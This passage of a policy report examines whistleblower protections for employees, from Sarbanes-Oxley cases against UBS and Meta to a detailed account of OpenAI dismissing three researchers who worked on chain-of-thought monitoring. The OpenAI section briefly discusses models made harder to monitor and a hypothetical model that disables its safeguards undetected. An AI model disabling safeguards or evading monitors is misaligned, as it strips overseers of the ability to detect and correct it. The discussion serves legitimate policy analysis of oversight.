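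Law firms disagreed about how much the ruling in Murray's case had changed. Holland & Knight's *No Retaliatory Intent Required?* (2024) told employers that the ruling contained nothing new, since it only confirmed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids the same kind of intentional discrimination as other employment laws. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024) said the ruling left the act among the most protective whistleblower statutes in the country, and noted that a dozen or so other federal laws use the same standard. Holland & Knight's view was closer to how the ruling turned out for Murray himself.

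The case went back to the Second Circuit, which threw out the verdict again in February 2025, this time over the definition of a contributing factor. The trial judge had told the jury that Murray's reports counted if they "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges found this too broad in two ways. "Tended to" let jurors consider whether whistleblowing tends to get people fired, rather than whether it helped get Murray fired. "In any way" covered effects that did not make his dismissal more likely. For example, if a company asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower, the report has affected how the dismissal happened without helping to cause it.

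The jurors had noticed the problem, even though the distinction is subtle. During deliberations they sent the judge a note asking whose conduct counted as UBS's, and whether it was enough that someone had taken the attitude "I'm not fighting for him".

Murray cited decisions from ten other appeals courts that had used the looser wording. The Second Circuit replied that none of those decisions had considered whether that wording was right for a jury, and that only three concerned Sarbanes-Oxley. One of the ten courts covers California and used the wording in a railway case. An AI engineer in San Francisco may therefore face an easier first stage than one in New York.

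The Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's second appeal in November 2025. Nearly fourteen years after UBS fired him, he had won at trial and in the Supreme Court but had no judgment he could collect. UBS also no longer had to pay $1.77 million toward his legal bills, according to Claims Journal (2025). Those bills were almost twice the award. Few workers could bring such a case if employers didn't have to pay a winning worker's lawyers. A lawyer who relies on that rule may wait a decade and receive nothing.

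### How often workers win

Murray got further than most workers who bring Sarbanes-Oxley claims. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 Labor Department decisions on such claims from the act's first three years. According to a summary in The D&O Diary, a blog on company directors' liability, workers filed 470 claims between August 2002 and July 2005. OSHA decided 361 of them and found for the worker in 13, or 3.6%. Workers who appealed to the department's judges won 6.5% of the time.

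Moberly found two main reasons for the low win rates. Officials and judges read the act narrowly and rejected many claims because the worker, the employer or the subject of the report fell outside its terms. When claims did fall within the act, OSHA usually decided that the report had not caused the dismissal. Compliance Week reports that employers won almost 90% of those causation disputes before OSHA's investigators, although the act makes causation easy for the worker to show and hard for the employer to rebut. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying the burden of proof. Ten years after the act, he found in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* that win rates were still low.

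The latest figures by statute from OSHA run to fiscal 2023. The table adds up its Sarbanes-Oxley decisions over six years.

| Outcome, fiscal 2018 to 2023 | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 9 | 1% |
| Settled | 156 | 19% |
| Dismissed | 466 | 58% |
| Worker moved the claim to federal court | 89 | 11% |
| Worker withdrew | 83 | 10% |
| Total | 803 | |

In fiscal 2023 alone, OSHA found for two workers and dismissed the claims of 73. Another 17 settled.

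### Weak claims, settlements or narrow law

The US Labor Department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and rejected 1,066 when the Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported defence lawyers' argument that workers lose because their complaints are weak. The lawyers must be right about some of these claims, because filing a complaint with OSHA is free and doesn't require a lawyer, and anyone who has just lost a job has a reason to look back for a memo that might count as a report.

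The 1% figure, though, mostly reflects which claims are left for OSHA to decide. A company that expects to lose will usually settle, and a worker with strong evidence and a good lawyer may prefer a jury, so OSHA gets the weaker cases. Suppose 35 of every 100 claims are sound, companies settle 20 of those, and workers take another 11 to court. OSHA would then decide 69 claims, four of them sound, so even a perfect investigator would rule for the worker in only 4% of all claims.

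If settlements count as success, about a fifth of workers got something from OSHA's process. The share has barely changed since fiscal 2007. For cases closed that year, the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported 21% across all the statutes OSHA enforced, but suspected the true figure was about 19%. Even if every worker who moved to federal court had also won, which is very unlikely, the share would be 32%. The figures don't include the size of the settlements, which may have ranged from a month's salary to years of pay.

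Poor investigation is another possible cause. In an audit of the year to October 2009, the Labor Department's inspector general found that about 80% of OSHA's investigations under three statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley, had missed at least one of eight essential elements (summarised in Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*). OSHA may have improved since then, but it now has fewer people to handle more complaints.

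When fear of a claim stops a company from firing someone, no one files a claim, so these figures don't include those cases. The win rate is therefore a poor measure of whether the act works, though it gives a fairly good idea of what a worker can expect if the company retaliates anyway.

### Baig's suit over WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025 under a narrow law, Sarbanes-Oxley. He alleged that Meta had breached a settlement with the FTC by failing to fix serious flaws. Schneier (2025), in *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security*, reports the complaint's claims that intruders took over about 100,000 WhatsApp accounts a day in 2022 and that as many as 400,000 users a day were losing access to theirs by 2024.

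The timing of Baig's dismissal helps his case. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, less than two months after he told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he had gone to the SEC, and a month after he told the company about his retaliation complaint to OSHA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). Meta said it dismissed him for poor performance.

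Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, dismissed the suit in March 2026 but let Baig file a new version. At that stage a judge assumes that the worker's factual claims are true, so Beeler did not decide whether WhatsApp was insecure or why Meta fired him. She held that he had not alleged enough to show that his reports concerned anything on the Sarbanes-Oxley list, which does not include breaking a promise to the FTC about users' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that his complaint did not set out a breach of SEC rules on cybersecurity disclosures, or the elements of securities or wire fraud. According to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, his reports also did not relate to internal accounting controls.

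The hospital engineer could lose in the same way if her original memo didn't connect the flaw to the company's statements to investors, even if her lawsuit did.

By late October 2026 Baig was on the fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the judge to dismiss it for good. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* describes Meta's newest argument, that Baig had not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his reports. If Meta is right, his claim fails, because managers cannot retaliate for reports they don't know about. Having to prove what managers knew is also a problem for anyone who reports in secret. An anonymous tip protects a worker until someone guesses who sent it, but if her manager guesses and fires her, she has to prove that the manager suspected her.

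### The order against Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams's former employer started the case against her, so she did not have to prove retaliation. She had been a policy director at Facebook, and when she lost her job she signed a severance agreement that barred her from disparaging the company and required disputes to go to arbitration. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir of her time there. Meta, formerly Facebook, went to an arbitrator, who issued an interim order against her within days.

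The order bars her from promoting *Careless People* or disparaging Meta, but it did not stop the book, which became a bestseller. Her publisher, Macmillan, said that the order did not affect it because it had never signed her contract with Meta, and that the arbitrator had not addressed the book's claims (Fortune, 2025).

In June 2026 Wynn-Williams asked a federal court in California to strike the order down. She had been under it for more than 15 months, with a $50,000 penalty for each prohibited statement, according to PPC Land. In the motion, her lawyers object that the arbitrator acted *ex parte*, without hearing her side (Selendy Gay, 2026). She also says she signed to keep health insurance for herself and two young children while she was still managing complications from childbirth. At a hearing in August, Meta answered that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted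 $780,000 (Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*).

Meta's argument has some force. She was an executive who received a large sum, and if people could keep the money and break their promise of silence, companies would stop paying for such promises. But the people who might have learned something from her were not parties to the agreement and were not compensated for what they lost. Paying for silence is also easier to defend when it covers gossip about colleagues than when it covers evidence of lawbreaking, and a general non-disparagement clause covers both.

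Anti-retaliation law gives her little help with this. She took her allegations to the SEC, the Justice Department and Congress, and statutes protect such reports, but her bestselling memoir is a disclosure to the public. Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on forced arbitration covers a worker's claims under that act, but not a company's claim that the worker broke a contract. Workers who sue under other laws can also be forced into arbitration. In 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan sent a former Meta manager's retaliation claim to arbitration because his suit did not describe conduct that qualified for a 2022 exception for sexual harassment cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025).

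### Two accounts of a dismissal at OpenAI

The safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed "adult mode", a planned version of ChatGPT that would allow sexual content. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI says it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

Under the two-stage test, she would lose if OpenAI's account is right and someone who did not care about her objections investigated a genuine complaint and dismissed her for it. She would win if the complaint was a pretext and a statute covered her objections. A third possibility is that the complaint was genuine but managers punished her more harshly than usual because they were tired of her objections. She should win in that case too, unless OpenAI could clearly prove that it would have dismissed anyone else for the same conduct.

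The useful evidence would be the date of the employee's complaint, the names of the people who decided, and the penalties OpenAI had imposed in similar cases. All of it is in the company's files, and a court can order the company to produce it only if the claim isn't dismissed first. Hers might be dismissed because OpenAI had not listed its shares and SB 53 protects warnings of danger only when they concern catastrophes. Her best hope would be California's section 1102.5, if she had reasonably believed that the launch would break a law, such as one that protects children.

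### Would a smaller loss produce more reports?

A lawsuit may compensate a worker years after a loss, while unemployment benefits make the loss smaller to begin with. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021) is a test of whether higher benefits lead more workers to report. It is by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, who also worked on the study of False Claims Act incentives. American states set their own unemployment benefits and raise them at different times. If fear of losing pay keeps workers quiet, complaints to OSHA about unsafe workplaces should increase after a state raises its benefits. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that they did.

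This is better evidence about fear than a survey because it measures what workers did. It is imperfect because a state that raises benefits may also be changing other things that embolden workers. It also concerns hazards such as unguarded machines, which endanger the workers themselves and which they can describe without revealing a trade secret.

Unemployment benefits would make little difference to an AI engineer. California has long capped them at $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks, for a total of $11,700. The hypothetical engineer paid $1 million a year earns more than that in a week. But unlike a retaliation claim, unemployment benefits pay out soon after the dismissal, and the worker does not have to prove why the company fired her, as long as it was not for misconduct.

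Suppose she has a one-in-five chance of winning $3 million after six years. Her claim is worth $600,000 on average, or about $450,000 today if she discounts future money at 5% a year. That is less than 6% of the $8 million career loss in the earlier example, so she would be sensible to give the right to sue little weight when deciding whether to report.

### Delay, equity, visas and the next job

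Early reinstatement is the obvious remedy for delay, but under Sarbanes-Oxley it depends on a favourable finding from OSHA, which made nine such findings in six years. A reinstatement order may also be hard to enforce. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), the Second Circuit overturned an injunction that required a company to obey such an order. SB 53's provision for early court orders is more promising, because a covered employee can go straight to a judge and needs to show only reasonable cause. An AI company may object to giving someone it distrusts access to its models again. It could instead pay her salary without restoring her access until the case ends, which labour lawyers call economic reinstatement.

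Equity needs a separate rule, because an order for back pay may not count shares that a worker would have earned later. A statute could include those shares in lost pay and let them keep vesting while the case continues. It would also have to set a date for valuing them. If the share price triples between the dismissal and the judgment, an award at the old price gives the worker a third of what colleagues with the same number of shares have. For shares she had already earned, a simpler rule would ban the company from cancelling them because she made a report or refused to sign an agreement.

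For a foreign engineer, the visa may be more urgent than the money. A worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country, but she has to wait 180 days before she can take a Sarbanes-Oxley claim to court. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States reserves for informants. Under current rules, a law enforcement agency must request the S visa and the information must concern crime or terrorism, so a warning about a lawful danger would not qualify.

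Congress could more simply let the engineer stay and look for work while her claim is pending. Immigration law already requires the government to create a process for H-1B workers to seek other jobs if they suffer retaliation for reporting breaches of the visa programme's own rules.

Future employment is the hardest loss to repair. Most statutes forbid blacklisting, but companies rarely explain why they did not call an applicant back, and a lawsuit puts the whistleblower's name in public records that recruiters can search. A court can award front pay, which compensates for future lost earnings, but judges are wary of estimating ten years of earnings in an industry that changes every few months. A settlement can require a neutral reference, which helps with employers who have no connection to her old company but does little at a rival laboratory where half the team used to work with her.

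## When does a warning become a breach of confidence? The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say dealing with outside safety experts was part of their work. Murray and Baig had clearly made reports, but the public does not know exactly what these three disclosed, and they deny giving away any secrets.

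### From a suspected leak to a letter from Congress

Korbak and Balesni studied "chain-of-thought monitorability", or how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. Both helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

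The dispute apparently began with a September news article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance while hiding more of its reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's later report on what followed. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for its source. That month, its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

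Accounts differ slightly on who was messaging Greenblatt. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in the three researchers' chats with him, while Free Press Journal says only "some of them" had been messaging him.

OpenAI was promising outsiders more access at about the same time. According to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea on September 12. Later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to partner with an independent auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later.

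In its first statement, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The statement did not describe the information or name the recipient. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

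On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about designs that are harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their work on limits that several companies might accept. They also said they had heard rumours about a board-level memo, but that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them. The table lists what each of them has said, including Korbak's and Balesni's later remarks about the reasons they were given.

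| | The researcher's account | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Talked to METR because that was his job, under policies that OpenAI was still writing; was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR | Which messages OpenAI objected to, and what its rules said when he sent them |
| Balesni | Worked on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable; consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material | What the material still contained, and who had approved sharing it |
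| Wang | Accidentally opened an executive's email through access that the IT department had failed to remove; told the executive within minutes | Whether OpenAI accused her of anything else |

OpenAI answered the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but gave no further details.

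Representative Greg Casar of Texas had been pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about security failures since August (Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). On October 29 he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested answers to their 11 sets of questions by November 13.

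As of early December, OpenAI was not known to have replied publicly. The twenty members of Congress wrote on their own and cannot compel an answer. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and the FTC are both investigating OpenAI over AI safety or security, but news of both inquiries had appeared by October 1, so the dismissals did not prompt them. Neither inquiry has been confirmed to cover the dismissals now. None of the three researchers was known to have sued by early December, but that means little this early, since they have until October 2027 just to complain to the California Labor Commissioner.

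### OpenAI's case

A company that invites evaluators in can still restrict what they see. METR and Redwood had spent six days inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, but permission to investigate that incident did not entitle them to learn the design of the next model. Design details are also easy to pass on, since an evaluator may work with several rival developers and a researcher who changes jobs takes what she knows with her.

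Disappearing messages make this worse from the company's point of view. Security staff can check which documents an employee shares through an approved system, but if she discusses a document in messages that delete themselves, they have to take her word for what she disclosed. OpenAI's policy lets staff go to the authorities without asking permission, so the company can argue that it never closed the most important route for whistleblowing.

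OpenAI had already dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. His case suggests that sharing without approval was risky two years before the 2026 dismissals, although the letter from the researchers fired in 2026 describes a sudden change in norms.

OpenAI has weakened its account by giving so little evidence for it. It may have good reasons, since describing the leaked information could leak it again, and a former employee might sue over a careless accusation. But it could publish the rules that applied in September without revealing any design. If those rules were as clear as the company says, publishing them would support its account.

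### The researchers' case

Korbak could hardly have done his job without giving METR information that was not public. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was writing its policies during it. An employee in that position has to make many small decisions about what to say, and a company that wants to dismiss him can later find fault with some of them. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that is accurate, OpenAI's objection seems to have gone beyond one leaked design.

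The three also had a record of internal dissent. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), summarizing the Wall Street Journal's report, describes them as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them. The subject was awkward for OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he wanted to prevent a race toward models that nobody can monitor. Two days later, Koch writes, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor.

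Some of the evidence for retaliation is weaker than it looks. The security team had started questioning people in September, so the White House accord probably had little to do with the timing of the dismissals, although the two days between them make OpenAI look hypocritical. The letter also mentions a petition on "pacing" AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. If the company were simply getting rid of outspoken staff, it could have dismissed many more. The researchers could reply that signing a petition is different from helping outsiders examine the company's models.

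Disappearing messages are also weak evidence of a leak, since people use them out of ordinary caution about hackers too. Many people who work on security use them routinely, and either person in a Signal chat can turn them on for both. The open letter does not mention Signal or Greenblatt, so it does not answer the most specific allegation, but the researchers have since denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

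### Was there a protected disclosure?

If the researchers' account is true, they did not blow the whistle to Greenblatt or METR, because they gave neither one any secret about wrongdoing or danger without OpenAI's agreement. The House Democrats therefore went further than the researchers' own defence in calling them "apparent whistleblowers". A lawyer could argue that the researchers made no such disclosure and that, if they did, the law protected it, but it is difficult to claim protection for a disclosure while denying that it happened.

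Their warnings inside the company are a stronger basis for legal protection. All three probably count as "covered employees" under SB 53, since their work dealt with the risk of losing control of a model. The law could protect a specific warning to a superior that a model might escape its developer's control, and such an escape could be more likely if nobody can follow the model's reasoning.

The documents that would show whether anything the researchers said was specific enough are not public. "We should keep our models monitorable" is a view about research policy, while "This model can disable its safeguards, and our monitors no longer detect it when it does" is much closer to what the statute requires, provided that the harm could reach the law's threshold. The researchers could also rely on section 1102.5 if they had told a manager that OpenAI was breaking a law, for example by publishing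 a false statement about its safeguards, but nothing public shows that they did.

### Was an outside safety group a permitted recipient?

SB 53 does not protect disclosures to METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company, even when the company has invited it in. Charlie Bullock of LawAI reads the law the same way, but in early October had no firm opinion on whether the firings were right.

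Even if the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had been in force, it would probably not have changed this. The bill allows reports to people "working for the employer", and Korbak could argue that this included METR, since OpenAI had brought it in to investigate. But a court might well decide that an independent investigator does not work for the company it is investigating. The argument would be even harder to make for Greenblatt, unless he was acting for OpenAI under some agreement.

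The EU directive would not normally have covered a private chat with a safety researcher either, even for an employee in Paris. An outside group is not a public authority, and a private message does not put information in the public domain, as the directive's rules on public disclosure require. However, the directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed an evaluator to do this, an employee could report breaches of EU law to the evaluator with full protection. But building a model that is harder to monitor is not obviously such a breach.

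### What each side would have to prove

If one of the researchers sued under SB 53 and could show that he had given a superior a protected warning, he would then have to prove that the warning contributed to his dismissal. Balesni's and Korbak's accounts of what they were told could hurt them in court, even though these accounts help them most in public. If OpenAI fired Balesni for talking too much to outside groups, and Korbak for how he communicated with METR, it fired them for something that the law doesn't protect. They would need evidence that the decision-makers also resented what they had said internally.

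OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. It would need to show that it sincerely believed they had broken its rules and that it dismissed other people for the same thing, but it would not need to recover the deleted messages or prove that any design reached Greenblatt. The useful evidence would be the wording of the policies at the time, any approvals from managers, and what happened to colleagues who used similar phone settings. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and dealt with board members and senior executives, so there should be messages that support or contradict him.

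Wang's case might look different from the other two because, if her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her over an accident that she reported within minutes and that its own IT department had made possible. A jury might find the dismissal so harsh that it doubted the stated reason. But at-will employment allows harsh dismissals, and unless Wang had made a protected disclosure, she would have no whistleblower claim for the jury to decide.

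Section 980 of the California Labor Code may also limit the phone checks. It generally forbids employers to ask for access to workers' personal accounts and messages, but it makes an exception for material that an employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A leak inquiry could easily qualify. But the same phone may hold an employee's messages to a lawyer or a regulator. Even if the investigators ignored them, a colleague who hears about the search may decide never to write such a message. A company could reduce that fear by having an outside lawyer search only for named recipients and dates, and by telling staff in advance that it will not look at contacts with the authorities.

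### Should evaluators be protected recipients?

The case for protecting reports to evaluators is that evaluators can understand a warning. California's Attorney General may have nobody who can repeat the engineer's hospital test. An evaluator with access to the model could repeat it within days, using her report to work out where to look.

Secrets disclosed to private groups may leak, because these groups are not bound by the rules that govern officials and their security varies. Some also campaign for particular policies. "AI safety organisation" has no legal definition, so a statute that protected disclosures to any such group would let employees choose a recipient because it already agreed with them.

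British law offers a partial model. The government's list of "prescribed persons" to whom workers can report includes a charity, the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, for concerns about child welfare. A worker who reports to someone on the list must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, which is a stricter test than for a report to her employer. An American regulator could similarly list a few AI evaluators and remove any that mishandled a report.

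A listed evaluator would need duties of its own. A workable set might be:

- to accept only what it needs to assess the danger, and never model weights;
- to keep reports on secure systems, with a record of everyone who reads them;
- to share them only with the regulator, or with the company if the employee agrees;
- to keep staff who handle a report away from work for the company's competitors for a period;
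- to pay a penalty for leaks, enforceable by the company as well as the state.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the first duty matters most. Suppose one warning in five is true, and acting on a true one averts $1 billion of harm. A regulator alone acts on 10% of true warnings, and an evaluator's help raises that to 30%, so the evaluator adds an average benefit of $40 million per warning. Suppose involving the evaluator also adds a 2% chance of a leak. If the leak is of a test log and would cost the company $1 billion, the average loss is $20 million and the arrangement is worthwhile. If the file contains a design or weights worth $10 billion, the average loss is $200 million, five times the benefit. Under any plausible numbers, limiting what an employee can hand over has a large effect on the result.

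That limit seems workable in the Astra case. OpenAI had disclosed that the model was harder to monitor. An employee worried about this could describe the kinds of misbehaviour the monitors now miss, with examples, without explaining the architecture that causes the problem. An evaluator might sometimes need to know the architecture to judge whether a fix would work, but it could ask the company or the regulator for that information.

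A narrower rule would protect employees who speak truthfully to an evaluator the company has already admitted, about the subject it was admitted to examine. This would cover much of what Korbak says he did. It might not cover Balesni's work between companies, and it would not apply to the email that Wang opened. The rule would also need to say when the protection ends. Redwood's visit lasted six days, and employees should not have to guess whether they would still be protected if they spoke to a Redwood researcher a month later.

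Even the narrow rule could backfire as long as companies can choose whether to give evaluators access. A company that fears its evaluator will become a protected channel for complaints can choose a more compliant evaluator, or none. Korbak and colleagues already worry that OpenAI will use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors see. Legislators could prevent this by making outside evaluation compulsory and having a regulator approve the evaluators.

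OpenAI could solve part of the problem without new legislation. The three researchers asked it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. A page of written rules could list the approved contacts, the material that needs permission and the person who can give it, and could require both sides to keep their messages. Employees would then know when they were taking a risk, and the company could much more easily show that it had dismissed someone for breaching confidentiality.

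## What protection costs companies, and what it saves

A whistleblower law can cost an employer money before anyone reports anything, because the company may have to write a policy, set up a reporting channel and train its staff. After a report, it may have to pay lawyers or keep an employee it would rather dismiss, and it may lose secrets or see its share price fall. Researchers have estimated some of these costs fairly well and others hardly at all.

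### Channels, training and investigations

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) for the EU directive contains the most detailed estimate of the cost to public and private employers, €748 million initially and €1.34 billion a year after that. More than half of the annual cost, €722 million, was for training, because the Commission assumed that each worker would spend half an hour a year learning what to do about wrongdoing.

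By the Commission's figures, an internal reporting channel cost an average medium-sized company €1,374 at the start and about €1,055 a year. Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, expect business groups to use the directive's current evaluation to push for raising the threshold for having to run one from 50 employees to 250. This would save a typical company with 50 to 249 employees that yearly cost.

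The Commission assumed that each report would take an hour to receive and two days to investigate, which comes to about €500 at €30 an hour. That may be about right for a report of forged invoices, but the hospital engineer's report would cost much more to investigate because someone would have to repeat her test. A week's work by ten engineers who each earn $1 million a year costs about $200,000, not counting the cost of any delay to the model's release.

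These are forecasts, and the current evaluation may not replace all of them with measurements. The Commission asked the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, unions and civil society, to contribute to the evaluation. The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026) examined the directive's effectiveness and relevance but not its cost. Only four of the 40 organisations that answered its questionnaire were businesses or employers' groups.

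The Commission had weaker evidence for the benefits than for the costs. It had no European data linking protection to better enforcement, so it modelled the link. It estimated that protection could recover €1.75 billion over ten years from fraud against the EU budget, about an eighth of what employers would spend in that time. The financial case therefore depended on other gains, especially in public procurement. A 2017 study for the Commission estimated that weak protection was costing the EU €5.8 billion to €9.6 billion a year in procurement alone, according to EUbusiness.

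In its procurement modelling, the European Commission assumed that protection can uncover 40% of fraud or corruption. That is optimistic, but assuming the benefits shrink in proportion, they would still cover employers' annual costs if protection uncovered only 6% to 9%. Most of that money would go to taxpayers, though, while employers would pay for the reporting channels.

The Commission also cited American research that put the benefits of whistleblower provisions at 14 to 52 times their costs, with a mean of 33. Because 33 is exactly halfway between 14 and 52, it may be only the midpoint of the range rather than an average of separate estimates. The Commission warned that the American system might include extra incentives.

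### Lawsuits and cautious managers

The Commission's estimate of employers' costs leaves out lawsuits by employees. Such suits are rare in the United States. OSHA closed 803 Sarbanes-Oxley claims in six years, or about 134 a year among thousands of companies. If each cost the employer $500,000 in legal fees and settlement, an invented figure, the total would be $67 million a year. But a single suit can be very expensive. UBS fought Trevor Murray for more than a decade and at one point faced a bill of $1.77 million for his lawyers, on top of what it paid its own.

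Companies don't record managers' caution about dismissing people as an expense, so economists have looked for its effects in employment figures. In 2006 David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab published a study of exceptions to at-will employment that state courts had adopted. They found that one exception, which lets workers enforce a company's implied promises of job security, reduced state employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%. They found no robust effect from the public-policy exception, which protects workers fired for such things as refusing to break the law.

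A whistleblower statute is more like the public-policy exception, because it protects workers who have done a particular thing and doesn't restrict other dismissals. Employers' caution about firing therefore probably costs little across the economy. The cost could still matter to a small AI company that keeps an unproductive engineer, paid $1 million a year, for six months longer than it wants to.

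### What a fall in the share price measures

Shareholders can lose far more from an allegation than a company spends on its reporting channel. *Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) found that when employees accused their companies of financial misdeeds, the companies' shares fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market over the five days around the news, and by 7.3% when the allegation concerned manipulated earnings. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, 2.8% is $42 billion.

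When an employee's report lowers a company's market value, most of the loss probably comes from the misconduct rather than the report. Suppose a company that investors value at $10 billion has hidden $200 million of losses. An employee reveals them, and the company's market value falls by $280 million. Investors had been counting $200 million that did not exist. The other $80 million reflects expected fines, legal fees, distraction and lost trust, and the company would have lost much of that whenever the truth came out. The report costs shareholders whatever they lose by having the truth come out sooner, plus the value of the chance that it would never have come out. Losing that chance is a poor reason to oppose whistleblower protection.

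Bowen and colleagues also found that the accused companies later restated their accounts more often, faced more shareholder lawsuits and performed worse than the control group. That suggests many of the allegations were true. Employees may speak up most at companies already in trouble, whose shares would have fallen anyway, which is the main reason to doubt that the allegations themselves lowered share prices.

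*The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) reports that the first leak of customer records from a bank in a tax haven sharply reduced the market value of banks known to help with tax evasion. The banks most involved lost the most, and banks with no known ties to evasion lost nothing. If investors had been worried about leaks in general, the uninvolved banks should have lost value too.

Single cases are much harder to interpret. Facebook's shares fell by almost 5% the day after Frances Haugen revealed her identity on television in October 2021. But Facebook's services also failed for about six hours that day, and technology shares fell generally.

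American shares rose relative to Canadian and global ones around key dates before the SEC's whistleblower reward programme began, according to research described in *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). Investors apparently expected the programme to do companies more good than harm, although other news about Dodd-Frank could also have moved prices.

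### Private losses and social losses

Some losses to a company are matched by gains to others, so they are not losses to society as a whole. When hidden losses come out, current shareholders are poorer, but the people who would have bought their shares at the inflated price are better off. A fine moves money from the company to the government. Hours spent on an investigation, however, are a loss to society, because the investigators could have done something else.

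| Cost | Loss to the company | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| Training, investigators and lawyers | Full cost | Full cost |
| Share price falls because hidden losses come out | Full cost to current shareholders | Little, since later buyers no longer overpay |
| Fines | Full cost | Little, since the government receives the money |
| A design leaks to a rival | Lost advantage | Usually less, since the rival gains; but companies have less reason to invest |
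| Model weights leak to criminals | Lost advantage | Possibly much more than the company loses |
| A weak employee keeps her job | Pay beyond what her work is worth | Whatever she could have produced elsewhere |

Companies may also face larger fines when employees report wrongdoing. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) links whistleblowers' involvement to higher penalties for companies and longer prison sentences for guilty executives, though this may be because whistleblowers come forward in worse cases. If their evidence does raise the penalties, companies pay more, but society may gain because other executives have more reason to obey the law.

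The cost of leaked secrets is the hardest to measure. Companies rarely say what a leak cost them, and courts that award damages usually value only the secrets in dispute. There seems to be no good estimate of how often protected reports to an authority lead to leaks.

### Fewer lawsuits

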